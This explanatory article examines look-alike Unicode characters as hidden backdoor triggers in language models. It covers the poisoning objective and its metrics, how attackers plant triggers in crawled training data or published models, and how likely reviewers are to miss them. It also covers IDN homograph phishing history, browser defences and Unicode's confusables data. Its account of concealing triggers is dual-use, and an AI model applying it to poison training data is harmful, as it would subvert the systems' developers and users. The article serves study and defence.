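# Look-alike characters as backdoor triggers in language models

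## Look-alike characters, backdoors and the argument that joins them

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. It can also be a letter that looks ordinary but has a different encoding, such as a Cyrillic а in place of a Latin a, so that a reader sees the usual word but the software receives a different string.

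Two subjects meet here, the encoding of text and the security of machine learning, and each has its own vocabulary.

### Characters, code points, glyphs and scripts

Nearly all modern software stores text according to Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". A character is an abstract unit of writing, and a glyph is the shape that a font gives it on the screen. One character can have many glyphs. W3C's *Internationalization Glossary* (2024) gives the example of the letter a in regular, bold and italic type. A script is a set of letters and signs used to write one or more languages. Russian and Ukrainian, for example, use different subsets of the Cyrillic script.

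Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each have a small letter o, and Unicode lists them as three separate characters.

| Glyph | Character | Script | Code point | Same number in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | Latin small letter o | Latin | U+006F | 111 |
| о | Cyrillic small letter o | Cyrillic | U+043E | 1086 |
| ο | Greek small letter omicron | Greek | U+03BF | 959 |

The three glyphs are identical or nearly identical in most fonts. But a program that compares code points treats the Latin o and the Cyrillic o as different numbers, just as it does o and q.

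Unicode encodes look-alike letters separately by design. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard's core specification, letters of different scripts are distinct characters even where they share a meaning, pronunciation or appearance. Whistler (2023) gives the reasons in a technical note. Readers of Latin, Greek and Cyrillic have long regarded them as separate scripts. Older encodings also kept them apart, so a universal standard that merged them could not have exchanged data reliably with existing text. Merging would also have broken the conversion between capitals and small letters. A shared capital B would have to become b in English, β in Greek and в in Russian, and software would need to work out which from the context. A few special-purpose systems did merge letters. One mobile-phone character set reused Latin capitals for the Greek capitals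 that resemble them, and it had to leave out Greek small letters. Look-alike characters are therefore a by-product of a sensible design, and future versions of Unicode are unlikely to remove them.

### Homoglyph, homograph and confusable

Writers on this subject use three words for visual resemblance, often loosely.

A homoglyph is a single character that looks identical, or nearly identical, to another. Cyrillic о is a homoglyph of Latin o. The resemblance depends on the font. The upright Cyrillic п looks like a small Greek pi, but the italic form customary in Russia looks much like a Latin n.

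*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines homographs as two different character strings that the same sequence of glyphs can represent. The name "paypal" in Latin letters and the same name with a Cyrillic а are homographs in this sense. (Linguists use the word for words with one spelling and several meanings, such as "lead".) Li and colleagues call their technique "homograph replacement", although they swap individual characters for homoglyphs, which makes the whole altered string a homograph of the original.

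In its general sense, "confusable" means "of similar or identical appearance", as the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* puts it. The technical sense comes from the Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), which publishes a table of characters that people easily mistake for others. Replacing each character of a string with the representative that the table assigns to it produces the string's skeleton, and two strings are confusable exactly when their skeletons are equal. A program can therefore decide whether two strings are confusable without using a font, whereas "homoglyph" describes what a person sees. The technical test does not always match appearance. The Consortium acknowledges that the test is sometimes overly inclusive, and two characters may look alike in some font without appearing in the table.

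### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure one

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in neural networks to a 2017 experiment with images. Researchers digitally added stickers to pictures of stop signs during training, so that the classifier later misread signs that bore the sticker. Early attacks on language models did the same with text. The attacker inserted a meaningless string such as "cf" into some training examples and changed their labels. Such a string is obvious to anyone who reads the sentence. Using a look-alike letter as the trigger is an attempt to hide it from readers.

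Training a backdoored model means pursuing two goals at once. The model should give correct answers on ordinary text, and it should give the attacker's chosen answer on text with the trigger. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the desired one, so the two goals become two sums. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Li and colleagues state is:

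$$\min_{M}\;\; \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(M(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(M(x \oplus \tau),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\ell$ the loss, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct output. The attacker puts the trigger $\tau$ into $x$ to get $x \oplus \tau$, and wants the model to respond with $y_t$. The first sum keeps the model useful, since its owner would soon discard a broken one, and the second installs the backdoor.

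The attacker does not need to compute the formula. It is the ordinary training loss on a dataset in which some examples contain the trigger and the attacker's label, so anyone who trains on that dataset in the usual way minimises both sums without knowing that there are two.

Researchers report three numbers about such an attack:

- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. If 300 examples out of 10,000 carry the trigger, the rate is 3 per cent. Li and colleagues call it the injection rate.
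- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If the model gives that output on 970 of 1,000 triggered test inputs, the ASR is 97 per cent.
- Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. The yardstick depends on the task. For translation, Li and colleagues use BLEU, a score of overlap with reference translations, and for question answering the share of answers that match the reference exactly.

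ASR and clean performance are only meaningful together. A classifier that labelled every comment "harmless" would be useless, but it would reach an ASR of 100 per cent for an attacker who wants that label. The definition of success also varies. Fendley and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one specific output, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong output. For models that write free text, some researchers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score between 0 and 1, for instance for how insulting the output is. The same ASR may therefore be harder to achieve in one paper than in another.

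### Two ways in

An attacker can corrupt the data, which Fendley and colleagues call data poisoning, or the model, which they call model poisoning. They complain that the literature often uses "poisoning" for both.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters training text but someone else trains the model. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who plants altered text on websites, where a developer's crawler collects it. Their attacker does not know the model's architecture or parameters and controls less than 3 per cent of the training data. In theory this attacker is fairly weak, but Fendley and colleagues point out that in practice many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, because the experimenters need some procedure to test against.

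In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model and publishes it, for example in an online repository of ready-made models. The victim downloads it without seeing the training text. The attacker can use any number of poisoned examples and can also rewrite the loss function. A very low poisoning rate, though impressive in the first setting, is nearly irrelevant here because no one else inspects the data. The attacker's main difficulties are that he has to persuade people to use his model and that the backdoor may have to survive any further training they give it.

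In many attacks, the altered example carries a wrong label. An abusive comment might be marked harmless, for example, and a careful annotator could object to that label without noticing the Cyrillic character. Researchers call an attack "clean-label" if every altered example keeps the label that a human would give it. A look-alike letter conceals only the trigger, so using one does not make an attack clean-label.

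Someone must also supply the trigger once the model is in use. Often the attacker types the altered text himself, but an innocent user can also supply it. Li and colleagues imagine people copying a prepared question from elsewhere and pasting it into a question-answering system.

### Backdoor or evasion

Look-alike letters can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. This is called evasion, and it is easy to mistake for a backdoor because the altered input may look identical in both cases.

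Suppose a program that sorts recipes into soups and desserts was trained only on text in ordinary letters. If someone replaces several letters in a tomato soup recipe with Cyrillic look-alikes, the program may fail to recognise the words that identify it as a soup and file it under desserts. The substitution has removed information, but the program may still classify the recipe correctly if enough of it remains legible.

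Now suppose an attacker had earlier slipped recipes into the training data, all labelled "dessert" and all with a Cyrillic letter in the same place. The program has learned to treat that letter as a sign of dessert. It still sorts recipes in ordinary letters correctly, but it files a soup recipe with that letter under desserts, even though every important word is intact. Here the substitution adds information, because training has given the letter a meaning.

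To tell a backdoor from evasion, an experimenter can give the same altered recipes to a program trained only on clean data. If that program makes the same mistakes, the look-alikes are confusing it and there is no need to suppose a backdoor. If it sorts the recipes correctly and the suspect program does not, the suspect program's training is responsible. An experiment that reports a high attack success rate (ASR) without this comparison may be counting some evasions as backdoor activations.

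The distinction also determines what a defender should examine. Defending against evasion means examining only the incoming text, while defending against a backdoor also means examining the training data and the model itself. Fendley and colleagues make the same distinction in their review, which covers only attacks that interfere with a model's training or its data and excludes attacks on already trained models.

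### The argument

The case for taking look-alike triggers seriously rests on five premises.

1. A person checking the text does not notice the substitution. This depends on the font, on the letters chosen and on how closely the person reads.

2. The substituted character reaches the tokenizer unchanged. A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens, the units (often pieces of words) that a model actually processes. If a spell-checker or a cleaning step turns the Cyrillic о back into a Latin o beforehand, the trigger is gone. Li and colleagues build this condition into their attack, which they propose only for systems that accept raw Unicode characters. For other systems they designed a different trigger, made of fluent computer-generated sentences.

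3. The tokenizer gives the substituted character different tokens from the ordinary letter. If both came out as the same tokens, no amount of training could teach the model to tell them apart. In the models that Li and colleagues attacked, the altered words turned into [UNK], a placeholder for anything that the tokenizer cannot represent.

4. The model learns to tie those tokens to the attacker's output from few examples, and otherwise behaves normally. The first half of this is a claim about ASR at a low poisoning rate, the second a claim about clean performance.

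5. The trigger does not occur by accident. Cyrillic letters turn up in English text for innocent reasons, for example when an article quotes a Russian name or when somebody forgets to switch keyboard layouts. If such text set off the backdoor, users would run into the strange behaviour and might report it.

If all five hold, neither reading the text nor ordinary testing reveals the backdoor, yet the attacker can set it off at will. The attack may still work if one fails. For example, a substitution that a careful reader would spot still works wherever nobody reads the text, and a trigger that occasionally fires by accident may go unexplained for a long time. In both cases, though, the backdoor is less well hidden than it would be if all five held.

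When the first two premises must hold depends on the route of attack. If the attacker poisons the training data, they must hold both when the altered examples enter the training set and when the trigger arrives in use. Cleaning the training text alone keeps the model from learning the trigger. Cleaning only the live input may leave a backdoor in the model, but the look-alike letter cannot activate it as long as the cleaning stays in place. If the attacker tampers with the model instead, the victim never handles the training text, so the live input is the only text left to check.

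## Phishing with look-alike domain names, and how well people spot it

The idea that readers overlook look-alike letters predates backdoors in language models. Most of the evidence for it comes from domain names, which identify websites (for example, paypal.com). In phishing, a fraudster lures people to a copy of a site they trust and collects the passwords they type there. If the copy's domain name also looks right, it can deceive even people who check the address first.

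### How a domain name can contain Cyrillic letters

Domain names originally allowed only the letters a to z, digits and the hyphen. These belong to ASCII, an older set of 128 characters that Unicode took over unchanged. Internationalised domain names (IDNs) allow other scripts, so a Russian newspaper can have an address in Russian. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, the first IDN specification came out in 2003 and did not change the domain name system, the directory computers use to find the machine behind a name. That system still receives only ASCII.

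The browser translates the name by rewriting each label (the part of a name between two dots) in an ASCII encoding called Punycode and putting "xn--" in front. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, from the documentation for Chromium, the browser code on which Chrome is built, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at.

The encoding is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the label "pаypal" with a Cyrillic а as its second letter:

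1. The encoder copies the ASCII letters in order and adds a hyphen, which gives "pypal-".
2. It computes one number that records both the missing character and its place. Cyrillic а has the code point U+0430, or 1072 in decimal, which is 944 more than 128, the first number beyond ASCII. Five letters leave six places where a character could go, numbered 0 to 5, and the а belongs in place 1. The number is 944 × 6 + 1 = 5665.
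3. It writes 5665 in letters and digits, where a to z stand for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 stand for 26 to 35. The result is "4ve", because 30 + 21 × 35 + 4 × 35² = 5665.
4. It adds the prefix, and the label becomes "xn--pypal-4ve".

Decoding reverses the steps. Dividing 5665 by 6 gives 944 with remainder 1, so character number 1072 goes after the first letter. The genuine "paypal" contains only ASCII and needs no encoding, so the name system receives two unrelated names, which can have different owners. Most browser defences choose which form of a suspicious name to display in the address bar.

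### From microsoft.com to apple.com

*The Homograph Attack*, a column by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher in the February 2002 *Communications of the ACM*, starts with a fraud from April 2000. An anonymous site copied the design of the Bloomberg news service and published a false story about a takeover of PairGain Technologies. The link to it used no look-alike letters, only a numerical address, but many readers believed the story, and PairGain's share price rose 31 per cent before it collapsed. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that a bloomberg.com with a Russian о or е could mislead even the most cautious reader.

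To prove that the attack was feasible, they registered a version of microsoft.com with Cyrillic с and о. It posed little danger at the time, since most browsers needed extra software to open such an address. They also proposed defences. A browser could colour foreign letters, or it could use a table of identical letters to compare a requested name with existing ones. They thought a ban on mixing alphabets too blunt, because it would block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com. (Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so the rules that browsers later adopted do not have that particular problem.)

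By early 2005 several browsers could open IDNs without extra software. Eric Johanson registered the PayPal name from the worked example and reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He warned that the trick worked for almost any domain, including those with a security certificate. Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*, a history on a tool-maker's website, lists Firefox, Safari and Opera among the browsers that displayed the false name as paypal.com. Internet Explorer was unaffected only because it could not display IDNs.

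Browser makers disagreed about who should fix the problem. According to the advisory on Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws, Opera's developers believed that they had implemented the standard correctly and planned no change. Mozilla (2005) temporarily showed every IDN as Punycode, then began to display IDNs normally under certain top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .com). CircleID, an internet-industry news site, reported that Mozilla's list of these domains had 21 entries, and that the organisations controlling registration under them, called registries, all had rules against homographs.

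That list left IDNs unreadable under many other top-level domains, and hundreds of new top-level domains were planned. In 2012, according to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, Firefox added a rule to show a label in Unicode if all its letters came from one script or from a few permitted combinations of scripts. Those combinations did not include Latin with Cyrillic, so Johanson's PayPal name would appear as Punycode.

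In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) showed a gap in this rule by registering a name that Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as аррӏе.com. All five letters of the first label are Cyrillic: а (U+0430), р (U+0440) twice, ӏ (U+04CF), which is used in several Caucasian languages, and е (U+0435). A check for mixed scripts passes the label because it contains only one script. The Latin ending doesn't affect the result because browsers check each label separately. The Punycode form, xn--80ak6aa92e.com, contains no readable part of the imitated name, unlike "pypal-4ve".

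Zheng reported the flaw to Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers fixed it in their code on 24 March, and he published his account on 14 April, as the fixed version was reaching users. Mozilla's developers declined to make a similar change to Firefox.

Chrome's new check used a set of 22 Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. Chrome would show a label in Punycode if all its Cyrillic letters came from that set and the top-level domain was in ASCII. This affected about 2,800 of roughly one million IDNs under .com, some of which might be ordinary words with honest owners. In the discussion under Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, critics of the check at Mozilla objected that it would make Cyrillic a second-class script. One of them remarked that users of the Latin alphabet would have resented such treatment if the internet had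 begun in Russia. He also said that he had never seen anyone lose anything of value through a name of this kind, and he thought the registries should prevent such registrations.

Others replied that the registries had failed to do so. A registry also has no control over subdomains, the labels that a site's owner adds in front of the registered name. The dispute was mainly about fairness and responsibility. The developers largely assumed that an ordinary user could not tell the two names apart.

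According to an April 2017 message on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, Microsoft's browsers showed or hid Unicode domain names depending on the language of the operating system. This protects English speakers who never read Cyrillic, but it leaves Russian speakers exposed. It also means that the owner of a Cyrillic name cannot know which customers will see it in Cyrillic.

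### What browsers and registries do now

Chrome's current rules cover all the imitations described so far, as well as names that use only Latin letters. Chromium's documentation gives these examples, each of which Chrome shows as Punycode:

| Name in Unicode | How it imitates the original | Why Chrome shows Punycode |
|---|---|---|
| ebаy.com | One Cyrillic letter among Latin ones | A label may not mix Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters |
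| аррӏе.com | Only Cyrillic letters, all resembling Latin ones | The top-level domain is neither Cyrillic nor known for hosting many Cyrillic names |
| googlé.com | Only Latin letters, one with an accent | Once Chrome removes the accent, the name has the same skeleton as a popular domain |

The Cyrillic check has become more lenient since 2017. The version Mozilla's developers discussed would also have displayed аррӏе.ru as Punycode, but the current one exempts .ru, .su and .ua. A name that passes every display check can still trigger a full-page warning if its skeleton matches that of one of the 500 most popular domains or of a site the user has recently engaged with. The warning does not appear for sites the user visits regularly.

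Firefox has moved partway towards these rules. Mozilla told the security news site Krebs on Security (2018) that its restrictions on mixing scripts had solved almost all spoofing with IDNs, but Mozilla (2024) later changed Firefox to show Punycode for labels made entirely of Thai look-alikes outside Thai domains. Recent Mozilla source code also contains a set of Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, for detecting spoofed names.

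Firefox's developers have been slower to accept checking domain names against a list of popular sites. Mozilla's *IDN spoofing* (2018), which requests such a check, is still open. It began with airfrạnce.com, which differs from the airline's name only by a dot under the second a. One developer objected that a list of popular domains would favour established businesses and leave everyone else unprotected. Another answered that phishing relies on reaching many people, so protecting the most visited sites protects the most people.

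Registries can block a look-alike name before it reaches a browser. When Chromium's developers tightened their rule on mixing scripts, they noted that the major registries already refused to combine Latin with any script except Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One developer recalled in a bug report to Mozilla that the tighter rule affected no names under .com, apparently because Verisign, which runs .com, enforced its own policy. But a single-script rule still allows an all-Cyrillic imitation, a point Punycoder makes about ICANN's current guidelines, which took effect in April 2025 for registries under contract with ICANN.

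### How well the rules work, and how often people meet such names

Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of these rules in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*. They tested five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. They treated each browser as a black box, using a program to feed it more than 9,000 test names and record which form it displayed. Every browser let some homographs through. The rules did not always grow stricter over time, as Chrome at one point started to display certain homographs again after blocking them.

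Punycoder reports the study's figures for 1,855 registered homographs. Chrome showed Punycode for 64.1 per cent of them, so more than a third still appeared in their deceptive form. Safari showed Punycode for 9.7 per cent and Firefox for 6.1 per cent. The figures are for browsers from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how Firefox behaves today.

In a report filed with Mozilla, researchers from the University of Illinois listed homographs that Chrome 83 still displayed in Unicode. Some imitated government and military sites, and others used letters from Latin Extended-A, a block of Latin letters with accents and other marks. A rule about scripts cannot catch these letters because they are Latin, so Chrome also compares whole names.

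Estimates of how often people encounter look-alike domain names have risen over the years. In *Cutting through the Confusion*, Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006) checked which look-alikes of known sites existed and whether anyone visited them. Most of the look-alikes they found replaced one Latin character with a similar one, and the sites behind them mainly showed advertisements. They followed 828 web clients for nine days, and the only look-alike sites any of them visited belonged to the owner of the original. They concluded that such attacks were rare and not severe.

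Although none of the 828 clients visited such a site, the rate among similar clients could be as high as about 0.4 per cent in nine days. At that rate, if clients behaved independently, a sample of this size would have a 5 per cent chance of containing no visitors. We also cannot tell from this result whether people would have noticed the false letters, because nobody in the sample had them on the screen.

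Akamai, a company that carries internet traffic, produced a much larger count. According to Punycoder, Akamai's analysts studied 32 days of look-ups in 2022 and found 6,670 active homograph domains, each looked up by at least one device. In total, 29,071 devices had reached one or more of these domains. Most of these devices made only two to five look-ups, which the analysts took as a sign that people had followed a deceptive link by accident. That is plausible, but a look-up record shows only that a device requested an address, not whether a person read the name or typed in a password.

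Mozilla's developers continued to doubt that the threat was large. In their reply to Mozilla's *The version 86.0.1 (64-bit) is vulnerable to homograph attack*, they said that there was limited evidence of active misuse, that ordinary phishing works well enough without look-alike names, and that such names stop being useful once they are on a blocklist. However, the look-alike domain airfrạnce.com had ended up on Google's Safe Browsing blocklist, apparently because someone had misused it.

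### What people notice

Hu and colleagues also ran a user study and found that homographs able to bypass browser defences were still "highly deceptive" to users. This directly supports the first premise of the argument about backdoors, that a person checking the text does not notice the substitution. However, the study used short names in isolation, chosen because they had passed the browsers' checks.

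If a font draws Cyrillic о exactly like Latin o, even the most careful reader can't tell them apart. Mozilla's discussion of the apple.com imitation began with a report that the false and genuine names looked identical on Windows and Linux, but that users might be able to distinguish them on Apple's desktop system because its font was slightly different.

Aleph Security (2020) compares the Latin letter h with three look-alikes, the Armenian հ (U+0570), the Cyrillic һ (U+04BB) and the Cherokee Ꮒ (U+13C2). In the font that Aleph Security describes as usual for browsers, only the Cherokee letter looked different. Lucida Sans Unicode was the only font available in Firefox that made all four distinguishable, while Chrome had many such fonts. The same four characters may therefore go unnoticed in an address bar but look obviously different in a blog post about them.

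A font may also lack the foreign letter. The software then takes the letter from another font, and its different weight or width may make it stand out. This is more likely with rare letters than with the Russian а, е and о, which most fonts contain.

Letters that are similar but not identical are harder to tell apart in small type. The dot under the ạ in airfrạnce.com may occupy only a pixel or two, and a link's underline can hide it. Enlarging the text makes the dot easier to see, but it doesn't help readers distinguish a Cyrillic о from a Latin o with the same outline.

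Attention is harder to measure, because people can fall for a false site without looking at its name. Readers of the PairGain story accepted a page whose address was a string of numbers. In the debate about popular domains, a Mozilla developer noted that people also fall for phishing sites whose names look nothing like the original. Experiments on phishing pages in general have found that attending to the address bar helps people somewhat, but highlighting the domain name there did not protect them effectively.

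A person can therefore be deceived either because they examined the letters and saw no difference or because they never examined them. Both are equally useful to a phisher, but the difference matters when judging a hidden trigger. Instructions to read more carefully could help people who never examined the letters, but would not help those who did if the glyphs are identical.

### From domain names to training text

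The evidence about glyphs applies directly to training data, because a Cyrillic о looks the same in a training sentence as in a web address if the font is the same. The relevant font is the one in the spreadsheet or labelling tool where someone inspects the data. An attacker who chooses a letter with a visibly different shape loses this advantage, and some published triggers use such letters.

The evidence about attention probably also applies to people who check training text, although the studies of domain names do not test this. These people usually read for meaning, or to decide whether a label is right. They have little reason to inspect the letters of an ordinary word in the middle of a paragraph, whereas someone about to enter a bank password has a reason to inspect a short domain name closely.

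Ordinary text lacks the protections that domain names have. No registry can refuse a sentence, and text editors don't switch to Punycode when a word mixes scripts, as browser address bars do. Zheng needed a name made wholly of Cyrillic look-alikes to get past the browsers, but an attacker who poisons text can use the older and simpler method of changing one letter in a Latin word. The attacker also has more letters to choose from, because text can contain capitals, while domain names appear in lower case. Cyrillic В, Н and К resemble Latin B, H and K much more closely than their lower-case forms resemble b, h and k.

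Being noticed can do more harm to an attacker who poisons training data than to a phisher. A phisher profits by deceiving a few recipients out of thousands, even if others notice and report the domain name. An attacker who plants 300 altered examples in a training set may lose all of them if a reviewer notices one and searches for the rest. If a reviewer reads all 300 and has an independent 1 per cent chance of spotting the substitution in each, the chance of missing every one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

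But few people read an entire training set. If the set contains 10,000 examples and the reviewer reads a random 200, about 6 of those will be altered, and the chance of noticing none of them rises to about 94 per cent. If the glyphs are identical, the reviewer will miss every altered example, however many they read, unless the wrong labels reveal them or a program compares the code points.

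## Unicode's data on confusable characters

The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters with *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, its Technical Standard 39. The list is meant to identify the substitutions that could fool a reader, which a comparison of code points cannot do because it treats every difference alike. The current version, 18.0.0, dates from 27 August 2026.

The standard covers identifiers, such as domain names, user names and variable names in programs. It does not restrict the characters in ordinary text. Its rules were designed for short names, so some of them work badly when used to check the sentences in training data.

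### The contents of confusables.txt

The list itself is a plain text file called confusables.txt, one of several in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026). Each line maps one character to its representative, which the standard calls a prototype. The line for Cyrillic с reads:

`0441 ; 0063 ; MA # ( с → c ) CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ES → LATIN SMALL LETTER C #`

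The first field is the code point of the Cyrillic letter, and the second is the code point of its representative, Latin c. The third field is left over from older versions and always contains "MA". Everything after the first # is a comment. A representative may consist of several characters. For example, the representative of œ is o followed by e. A character without a line in the file is its own representative.

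The number of entries in the list changes from version to version. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the software developer paultendo, gives 6,565. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) counted 6,296 pairs when Unicode contained 137,928 characters, so the list covers only a small part of Unicode.

Erik van der Poel collected candidates by running a program over a large number of fonts to find characters with identical glyphs in the same font. Mark Davis, one of the standard's two main authors, later did the same with the fonts on Windows and the Macintosh. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed more lists, and some of them were native speakers of languages with other writing systems. The compilers then looked at the candidates in common fonts, especially the ones that operating systems use in their menus and windows. They removed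 a pair only if its characters always looked different at common sizes.

That rule lets in a good deal, as three of the entries for Latin e show:

| Character | Code point | Name | Appearance beside a Latin e |
|---|---|---|---|
| е | U+0435 | Cyrillic small letter ie | Identical in most fonts |
| ҽ | U+04BD | Cyrillic small letter Abkhasian che | Similar, with an extra stroke on the left |
| ℮ | U+212E | Estimated symbol | Plainly different: a broad, heavy sign found on packaged goods in Europe |

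A reader will probably miss the first of these in the middle of a word, but will immediately notice the third, as in "thre℮". Yet the three lines have the same form, and the file contains no score for how similar the characters look. A character's presence in confusables.txt is therefore weak evidence that a reader would miss a trigger made from it.

Other lists do separate near-perfect matches from looser ones. A table of domain-name rules on a mailing list of IANA, which keeps the internet's central registries of names and numbers, describes Cyrillic а and с as identical to Latin a and c. It treats them as variants, so a registry can refuse a name that differs from an existing one only in those letters. ICANN (2021) has a list of merely confusable glyphs, which pairs e with ҽ, b with the Cyrillic soft sign ь, and the two letters "bl" with the single Cyrillic letter ы. The Unicode Consortium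 also has a stricter file, intentional.txt, which selects characters that a typeface designer would probably draw identically on purpose.

Punctuation has look-alikes too. The source code of Swift, Apple's programming language, includes a list derived from the Unicode data, *Confusables.def* (2020). It pairs the semicolon with the Greek question mark (U+037E), which has the same shape. It also pairs the left parenthesis with a wide left square bracket, though few people would confuse the two.

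### How a program computes a skeleton

The skeleton procedure turns the list into a test for whole strings. It begins by putting the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. In text without right-to-left letters this changes nothing, and four steps remain:

1. Split each accented letter into a base letter and a separate accent, so that é becomes e plus an acute accent. (Unicode calls the resulting form NFD.)
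2. Delete characters that are normally invisible, such as the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling uses to keep two letters from joining.
3. Replace every remaining character with its representative.
4. Repeat step 1, in case the replacements have introduced something that needs splitting or reordering.

The result is the string's skeleton. Here are five examples, of which only the second contains a character from outside ASCII:

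| String | Replacements in step 3 | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| paypal | None | paypal |
| pаypal, with U+0430 as its second letter | а → a | paypal |
| paypa1, ending in the digit one | 1 → l | paypal |
| modem | m → rn, twice | rnodern |
| modern | m → rn, once | rnodern |

The first three strings have the same skeleton, so each is confusable with the other two. The procedure keeps accents, so the skeleton of "googlé" differs from that of "google". Chrome therefore has to remove accents before it compares domain names.

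The last two rows depend on the entry for m, whose representative is the pair rn because the two can look alike in small type. "Modem" and "modern" are both English words, and the test correctly matches them, since a hurried reader could mistake one for the other. But a program that replaced each word in a text with its skeleton would write "rnodern" for both. Nobody could tell from the word alone which one the author had used, and every other word containing an m would also be misspelt.

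Replacing characters by appearance would damage more than spelling. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so replacing it would double the number. The long s of old books, ſ, means s, but the list maps it to f because it looks like one. It is one of the characters that paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* collects by comparing the list with NFKC, a Unicode procedure that rewrites characters according to what they stand for.

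The Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalise text or showing them to users. It likens them to hash codes, the short values that programs compute from data to compare items quickly. Skeletons can also change, because a new version of the file may give a character a different representative. Programs that store skeletons must then recompute them.

### Scripts and restriction levels

The standard divides confusable strings by the scripts they use. For this purpose, it ignores digits, punctuation marks and many symbols, which don't belong to any particular script. A string counts as single-script if at least one script covers all its other characters.

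| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script confusables | Confusable strings that share a script | "ljeto", Croatian for "summer", and "ǉeto", where one Latin character (U+01C9) stands for both l and j |
| Mixed-script confusables | Confusable strings that share no script | "paypal" and "pаypаl", where both a's in the second are Cyrillic |
| Whole-script confusables | Mixed-script confusables that are each single-script | "scope" in Latin and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic |

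"Pаypаl" mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, so neither script covers the whole string and it has no script in common with "paypal". A trigger that replaces one letter of an English word with a look-alike from another script also creates a mixed-script confusable pair. Whole-script confusables, such as Zheng's 2017 imitation of apple.com, are a subset of mixed-script confusables.

Having a whole-script confusable doesn't make a string suspicious. Latin and Cyrillic look so similar that a search for such counterparts will flag many legitimate words in both scripts. The Consortium's example is "circle", which has the Cyrillic counterpart "сігсӀе". Either string would be normal under a top-level domain in its own script, and a browser has reason to warn the user only when the string and the top-level domain are in different scripts.

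A second classification looks at one string by itself and does not ask what it resembles. It has six restriction levels, each of which permits everything that the level before it permits:

| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | circle |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script | сігсӀе, all in Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin together with Japanese, Korean or certain Chinese writing | Tシャツ, Japanese for "T-shirt" |
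| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin together with one other script in everyday use, except Cyrillic and Greek | Latin with Thai |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the list that the program accepts in identifiers | 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾, in letters meant for mathematics |

The word "pаypal" with one Cyrillic letter is at level 5, like Toys-Я-Us, so a program that accepts only levels 1 to 4 will reject it. "Ѕсоре" entirely in Cyrillic is at level 2 and will be accepted. The mathematical letters in the last row belong to no particular script, so a program that checked only scripts would pass them as single-script. Only the separate list of accepted characters keeps them out. The same is true of the odd sign in "thre℮", though almost any reader would notice it. A script check easily catches the Cyrillic е, which readers miss.

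### Why the list is a matter of judgement

The Consortium states that confusability "cannot be an exact science". It depends on the reader as well as the font. A reader who does not know what an accent means in a language may overlook it, while someone who writes that language every day will not.

Scoring how similar each pair looks would represent these degrees better, but the Consortium decided against it because it would take far more computation and more sophisticated data. Comparing skeletons is fast, but it can only give a yes-or-no answer. Also, if A has the same skeleton as B, and B the same as C, then A and C must have the same skeleton. But A and C may not look alike, because small differences add up along a chain.

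The dotless ı of Turkish, for example, looks different from i, but an accent above an i replaces the dot, so the accented forms of the two letters look the same. The file therefore treats ı and i as equivalent everywhere. The wide square bracket that Swift's list pairs with a parenthesis probably got there similarly, through a bracket whose shape lies between the two.

ICANN's experts on the Latin script had the same problem with one of their pairs. If they had declared the pair variants, the chain would have made two Armenian letters variants of each other, although the Armenian panel had never identified them as such. That panel was no longer available to discuss the matter, so ICANN kept the pair in the weaker category of confusables.

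The data also has gaps. The compilers concentrated on characters that the standard recommends for identifiers, and they acknowledge that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need more attention. The file can map a single character to another character or to a sequence, but it cannot map one sequence to another. It therefore cannot record that, on some very common systems, the Tamil word "shri" looks exactly the same whether it is written with ஶ (sha) or ஸ (sa), two letters that are normally easy to tell apart. For some scripts, other bodies compile their own data. ICANN's *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the Thai Script* (2026), for example, is a set of mappings for judging whether two domain names are too similar.

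### Searching for look-alikes by comparing images

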